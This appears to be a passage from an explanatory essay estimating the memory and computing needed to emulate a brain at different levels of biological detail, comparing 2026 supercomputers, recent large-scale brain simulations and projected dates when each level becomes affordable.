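A laboratory can scan preserved tissue faster by dividing it among more microscopes. It cannot divide a living brain this way, because the neurons have to stay connected during recording. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect maps of large brains to become feasible while recordings of single neurons still cover only a small part of them. The larger the brain, the more a modeller will have to infer from anatomy and molecular labels. Schons calls this approach speculative and surprisingly underexplored, and suggests that a series of studies costing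 tens of millions of dollars could help establish which data the approach requires.

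## What it costs to run a finer model

To run a model built from a scan, a computer has to store the model's state and update it at every time step. The memory required depends on how many values the model tracks. The amount of computing depends on that number too, but also on how often the computer updates the values and how much arithmetic each update takes, so it grows much faster than memory as models become finer.

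### Memory and computing at each level

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated both requirements for emulating a human brain in real time, meaning the computer takes one second to simulate one second of brain activity. An operation here is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition. The figures are rough, to about the nearest factor of ten.

| Level | What the model tracks | Memory, in terabytes | Operations per second |
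|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Analog network population model | 10^8 populations, 10^13 connections | 50 | 10^15 |
| 4. Spiking neural network | 10^11 neurons, 10^15 connections | 8,000 | 10^18 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 10^15 compartments, 10 variables in each | 10,000 | 10^22 |
| 6. Metabolome | 10^16 compartments, 100 substances in each | 10^6 | 10^25 |
| 7. Proteome | 10^16 compartments, 1,000 substances in each | 10^7 | 10^26 |
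| 8. States of protein complexes | As level 7, with 10 states per protein | 10^8 | 10^27 |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | As level 7, with 100 states or locations per substance | 10^9 | 10^30 |
| 10. Single molecules | 10^25 molecules | 3.1 × 10^14 | 10^43 |

At level 4, each connection takes up eight bytes. Four record where it leads and four hold its changing state. The roadmap allows ten operations to update a connection and 1,000 updates a second:

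memory = 10^15 × 8 bytes = 8,000 terabytes

computing = 10^15 × 10 × 1,000 = 10^19 operations per second

The roadmap prints 10^18 for this row, a tenth of what its own entries multiply to, and does not explain the difference.

At level 5, each compartment has ten variables of one byte each. Updating it takes 1,000 operations, 10,000 times a second:

memory = 10^15 × 10 bytes = 10,000 terabytes

computing = 10^15 × 1,000 × 10,000 = 10^22 operations per second

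Adding ion channels raises the memory needed by only a quarter, because the roadmap assumes one compartment per connection and ten bytes for each instead of eight. The computing power needed rises 10,000-fold by the roadmap's printed figures, or 1,000-fold if level 4 needs 10^19 floating-point operations per second. A laboratory could afford to store such a model long before it could afford to run it in real time.

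The jump to level 10 is far larger, because molecules move so quickly that the model needs 10^15 steps per second. A machine that did 10^20 operations a second would take more than 200,000 times the age of the universe to compute one second of brain activity. Simulations that follow individual atoms usually cover billionths of a second or less, and a few millionths at most, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. An ion channel can take far longer to open, up to thousandths of a second. Zanichelli and colleagues expect such simulations to supply numbers for coarser models rather than to run a brain.

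From level 4 upwards, simulating the body and its surroundings adds little to the computing required. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a convincing environment for all the senses would take several hundred trillion operations a second, which is a large share of what level 3 requires but less than a thousandth of what level 4 requires.

### Why the 2025 estimates are lower

Zanichelli and colleagues worked out the computing requirements of two designs. The simpler one uses integrate-and-fire neurons. The more detailed one gives each neuron five compartments with Hodgkin–Huxley ion channels, and synapses that weaken with use and recover. They concluded that the detailed design could emulate a human brain in real time on a cluster about as capable as Colossus, which the AI company xAI built from 100,000 graphics processors. Colossus can in theory do about 10^20 operations a second, a hundredth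 of the roadmap's figure for a model with ion channels.

The number of compartments explains most of this gap. The roadmap has 10^15 of them, whereas five for each of 86 billion neurons is only 4.3 × 10^11, or about 2,300 times fewer. Zanichelli and colleagues say that a Hodgkin–Huxley neuron takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand operations per millisecond of brain time. At 1,000 operations per compartment, the neurons would need:

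86 billion × 5 × 1,000 × 1,000 = 4.3 × 10^17 operations per second

The synapses would cost more. With 10^14 synapses, ten operations per update and 10,000 updates a second, they would need:

10^14 × 10 × 10,000 = 10^19 operations per second

In this example, a modeller could give every neuron about 100 compartments before the neurons needed as much computing as the synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that highly detailed models could need hundreds per neuron. Wang and Aimone also think that dendrites and learning might eventually make neurons need more computing than synapses (*On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, 2024).

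The number of synapses is another source of disagreement. The roadmap assumes 10^15, at the top of the range of current estimates. Using 10^14 instead would cut the level 4 figures by a factor of ten.

The lower estimates from 2025 are also for less capable emulations. Neither design includes neuromodulation, glia or long-term plasticity, so an emulation based on either one could not form new lasting memories.

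### The machines of 2026

*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes LineShine, a new supercomputer in Shenzhen with 22,680 nodes, each with two processors and its own memory. LineShine's totals in the table are the figures for one node multiplied by 22,680. The other two rows come from Zanichelli and colleagues, except for the memory figure for Colossus, which is based on an assumed 80 gigabytes per processor.

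| Machine | Peak operations per second | Precision | Memory, in terabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, United States | 1.7 × 10^18 | 64-bit | 5,400 |
| LineShine, China | 2.7 × 10^18 | 64-bit | 13,000 |
| Colossus, as first built in 2024 | 10^20 | 16-bit | 8,000 |

All three machines reach the roadmap's printed figure for level 4. LineShine has enough memory for level 5, but it would need to be about 3,700 times faster to run that level in real time. AI clusters have grown since 2024, and xAI planned to double Colossus soon after building it. Even a cluster with ten times Colossus's original peak would be ten times too slow for level 5 and 10,000 times too slow for level 6.

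Colossus's peak speed would also be hard to reach when running a brain model. The peak is for multiplying large tables of numbers, which is most of the work in training AI, while a brain model makes many small updates scattered through memory. The ordinary arithmetic units on the same 100,000 processors can do about 6.7 × 10^18 operations a second at 32-bit precision, a fifteenth of the peak.

Low precision causes errors of its own. Suppose a small steady current should eventually raise an integrate-and-fire neuron from −70 to −65 millivolts (mV), with a time constant of 20 milliseconds. In the first step of 0.1 milliseconds, the voltage should rise by:

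5 / 20 × 0.1 = 0.025 mV

A 16-bit number near 70 can change only in increments of 0.0625, so the computer rounds the result back to −70. This happens at every later step, so the voltage never changes. A programmer could avoid this by storing the distance from the resting voltage or by using more bits for voltages. The roadmap's single byte per variable is even coarser. If ion-channel models needed four bytes per variable, level 5 would take 40,000 terabytes, more than any of the three machines has.

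### Why moving data is slower than arithmetic

Processors have improved faster than memory and the connections between chips. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak processing speed has tripled, while the speed at which chips read memory has grown 1.6-fold and the speed at which they exchange data has grown 1.4-fold. Over 20 years, that compounds to increases of about 59,000-fold, 110-fold and 29-fold.

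Updating a brain's 10^14 synapses 10,000 times a second would take about four times LineShine's peak arithmetic speed. If each synapse occupies eight bytes, the machine would also have to read 8 × 10^18 bytes a second, 44 times what its fastest memory can deliver, so faster arithmetic would not help without faster memory.

Programmers can avoid most of this reading by updating a synapse only when a spike arrives. The depressing synapse described earlier recovers along a known curve, so a computer can work out its state after 50 milliseconds with one formula instead of 500 small steps. If neurons fire about once a second, this cuts each synapse's updates from 10,000 a second to about one.

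Zanichelli and colleagues expect this event-driven method to cut the total computing by a few orders of magnitude. With the round numbers used above, the total would fall only about 25-fold. Ion channels change continuously, so the computer would still have to update the five-compartment neurons at every step, which takes 4.3 × 10^17 operations a second. The method also works less well when many neurons fire at high rates, because keeping track of the spikes then takes a lot of computing.

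Spikes also have to travel between processors. In Feng and colleagues' simulation, the average message was only 357 bytes, while network links work best with packets of several thousand bytes. Each process had to send its spikes to about 19,000 others on average. The team grouped messages bound for the same part of the machine. It also sent messages while the processors were busy with other work, which was possible because simulated spikes took an average of 76 time steps to reach their targets. Depending on the test, these changes made the program 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as it was with a standard method of communication.

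Adding processors brings diminishing returns. When the team simulated half a brain and doubled the nodes from 9,216 to 18,432, efficiency fell from 93% to 71%, because each processor had too little work to do while it waited for messages. In the full human-scale run, LineShine sustained 2.4 × 10^16 operations a second, about 1% of the peak speed of the nodes it used. A forecast based on peak speed could therefore be wrong by a factor of about 100.

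### The largest simulations so far

*Digital Twin Brain* (2023), a preprint from the group behind the Fudan simulation, lists the slowdowns of earlier large models. A slowdown of 100 means that one second of brain activity takes 100 seconds to compute.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat visual cortex, on 147,456 processors | 1.6 billion | 0.9 trillion | Point neurons | 643 for each spike per second of average firing |
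| Network on Japan's K computer | 1.9 billion | 11.1 trillion | Point neurons | 2,482 |
| Human scale, Fudan, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Point neurons | 120 |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | Many compartments with ion channels | Not announced |
| Human scale on LineShine, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Point neurons | Not given |

The Fudan model had over four times as many synapses as the network on the K computer and ran about 20 times faster. Wang and Aimone concluded that the largest machines could almost model every synapse in a human brain. That conclusion applies to models with simple neurons, and the Fudan model still ran 120 times slower than real time.

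Feng and colleagues' 2026 simulation reached 100 trillion synapses, the low end of estimates for a human brain. Its main phase took about 2,900 seconds of computing, but the paper does not state how long a period of brain activity that covered.

The mouse simulation is smaller but much more detailed. Dueweke (2025), writing for the Allen Institute, describes a model of 86 connected brain regions in which electrical currents flow through each neuron's branches. It ran on nearly all of Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer capable of more than 4 × 10^17 operations a second. A human brain has about 3,800 times as many synapses as this model and 9,600 times as many neurons, so simulating one in the same detail and at the same speed would take thousands of Fugakus. Their combined peak would be 1.5 to 3.8 × 10^21 operations a second, not far below the roadmap's estimate for level 5.

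None of these simulations is an emulation. Feng and colleagues used MRI scans to estimate the number of neurons in each part of the brain, and another kind of MRI to estimate the probability of long-range connections. They divided the cortex into 18,432 blocks of about 870,000 neurons each, and the rest of the brain into blocks that average about 46 million. The scans therefore give the odds that neurons in two large blocks connect, and a random number generator chooses the individual synapses and their strengths. Different random numbers would produce a different simulated brain that fits the scans equally well.

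The team used this randomness to save memory. Instead of storing a synapse, the program can recreate it when needed by giving the random number generator the same starting number. Together with a more compact index, this cut memory use to 22% of the original in a test on part of the brain. But it works only for synapses that are random and never change. An emulation could not use this method because it has to store the connections that a scan found and change their strengths as it learns.

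The mouse cortex model comes closer in its neurons but not in its wiring. It combines data from the Allen Institute's databases of cell types and connections, so it does not copy any one mouse. It also covers only the cortex, which has about an eighth of a mouse's neurons, and the published run simulates the cortex at rest.

### When each level might become affordable

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated when a computer fast enough to emulate a brain at each level of detail would cost $1 million. They assumed that the computing a dollar buys would grow tenfold either every 3.7 years, an optimistic trend drawn from supercomputers, or every 6.4 years, a cautious one drawn from ordinary computers. They also calculated how much sooner a project could start if it spent $1 billion.

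The last column below updates their billion-dollar dates. It starts from El Capitan's speed in 2024 and a typical supercomputer price of $600 million, or about 2.9 × 10^18 operations a second per billion dollars, and applies the same two growth rates.

| Level | Roadmap, $1 million | Roadmap, $1 billion | Updated, $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2019–2042 | 2008–2023 | Already affordable |
| 5 | 2033–2068 | 2022–2049 | 2037–2047 |
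| 6 | 2044–2087 | 2033–2068 | 2048–2066 |
| 7 | 2048–2093 | 2037–2074 | 2052–2072 |
| 8 | 2052–2100 | 2041–2081 | 2056–2079 |
| 9 | 2063–2119 | 2052–2100 | 2067–2098 |
| 10 | 2111–2201 | 2100–2182 | 2115–2181 |

The optimistic trend predicted that $1 billion would buy enough computing for level 5 in 2022, but in 2024 that sum bought only about 1/3,400 of what was needed. The cautious trend was more accurate. It predicted 10^18 operations a second for $1 billion by 2023, and El Capitan passed that speed in 2024 for less money.

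The roadmap concluded that human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if ion-channel models are detailed enough. The updated dates still allow this, but only if the model runs at the machine's peak speed. If a level 5 model used 1% of the peak, as the LineShine run did, it would need a machine 100 times faster, which would arrive 7 to 13 years later. A machine that computed at lower precision could arrive sooner.

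If emulation needs level 6 rather than level 5, it will arrive 11 to 19 years later, because the model has to track a hundred substances in each compartment. Moving from level 6 to level 7 adds only 4 to 6 years. So if protein concentrations turn out to matter, most of the delay will come from the step to level 6, where the model first has to include the cell's chemistry.

Animal brains would be emulated before human ones. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a mouse has 0.1% as many synapses as a human, which would bring every date forward by 11 to 19 years for a mouse. On the updated figures, $1 billion would buy enough peak speed for a level 5 mouse emulation in about 2026 or 2027, though at 1% efficiency the date would move to the 2030s.

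### Running slowly and simplifying later

An emulation could start sooner if it ran slower than real time. At a thousandth of real time, level 5 needs 10^19 operations a second instead of 10^22. The simulated body and environment would slow down by the same factor, so the emulation would not notice. But it would need just as much memory, because the computer still has to hold the whole brain.

A slow emulation is good enough for some tests. At the Fudan model's speed, a five-minute memory task would take ten hours. But an emulation that needed three months to adapt to a generic spinal cord would take 30 years to do it, and one year of learning would take 120. An emulation this slow also could not hold a conversation with anyone outside the simulation. Running several copies would let researchers do more short tests at once, but it would not shorten the long ones.

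A slow machine could also run the detailed reference simulation that simpler models have to match. At peak speed, LineShine would simulate one minute of a level 5 brain in about two and a half days. At 1% of its peak, the same minute would take more than eight months.

If the reference run showed that five compartments per neuron were enough, engineers could cut the number of compartments 2,300-fold, and later emulations would be far cheaper. But a minute of activity would not show whether the simpler model learned correctly over weeks. The first emulation would therefore have to run in full detail for much longer, or its makers would have to accept a simplification they had checked only briefly. Either way, the first emulation would be no cheaper, because the simplification could be used only after the full-detail run.

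### Fitting and testing many versions

The figures so far are for running a finished model. Before that, researchers have to find values for everything the scan did not determine, which means running many versions that turn out to be wrong. Zanichelli and colleagues do not estimate how much computation this takes, because it varies too much with the model, the data and the fitting method.

Suppose a team tests 1,000 versions of a human emulation on ten minutes of activity each. This would take about a week on one machine running in real time, and more than two years at the Fudan model's speed. A thousand versions is also few, since the study of the lobster's three-neuron circuit needed 20 million.

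Training is more efficient than trying versions at random. The fly vision model was trained with a method that works backwards through a run to find how each value contributed to the error. In its simplest form, this method requires a record of the model's state at every step. For 10^14 synapses at eight bytes each, the record of one second of activity, simulated in 10,000 steps, would fill 8 million terabytes. Programmers can save only some of the states and recompute the rest, which takes less storage but more computing.

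The best way to keep these costs down is to fit small parts first. A laboratory can adjust a model of one type of neuron against recordings from a few cells, then reuse it millions of times. But some errors, such as a brain area amplifying its input too strongly, appear only when the parts run together, so the laboratory would still need some runs of the whole-brain model to find them.

### Optimists and sceptics in 2026

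The people who build these simulations are mostly optimistic. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, who worked on the mouse cortex model and co-wrote the 2025 report, told Dueweke that it "shows the door is open" to much larger and more precise models. The report says real-time emulation of a human brain may be feasible "in the not-too-distant future", at first on very large clusters. Feng and colleagues describe their software as a credible path towards whole-brain simulation on the largest supercomputers.

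A sceptic can accept all of this and still expect a long wait, because faster computers do not supply the missing biological knowledge. Some of the best evidence for this view comes from *CerebroSim*, in which Feng and colleagues left out learning despite having one of the world's fastest machines. They judged the biological evidence too weak to set learning rules across the whole brain, and they also name the shortage of detailed recordings as a key challenge. Wang and Aimone add that slow processes such as the growth of new synapses take weeks or months, so studying them would require models to run much faster than real time. No human-scale simulation has yet been shown to reach even real time.

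The length of the wait depends on how much detail learning requires. If a few extra variables per synapse are enough, the computers for a human emulation nearly exist, and researchers are waiting mainly for data. On the updated figures, computers could also run level 5 by Schons's optimistic date of the late 2040s, provided the software used most of the machine's speed. If lasting memory depends on chemistry that a model must track substance by substance, $1 billion would not buy a fast enough computer until 2048 at the earliest, and more probably the 2060s.
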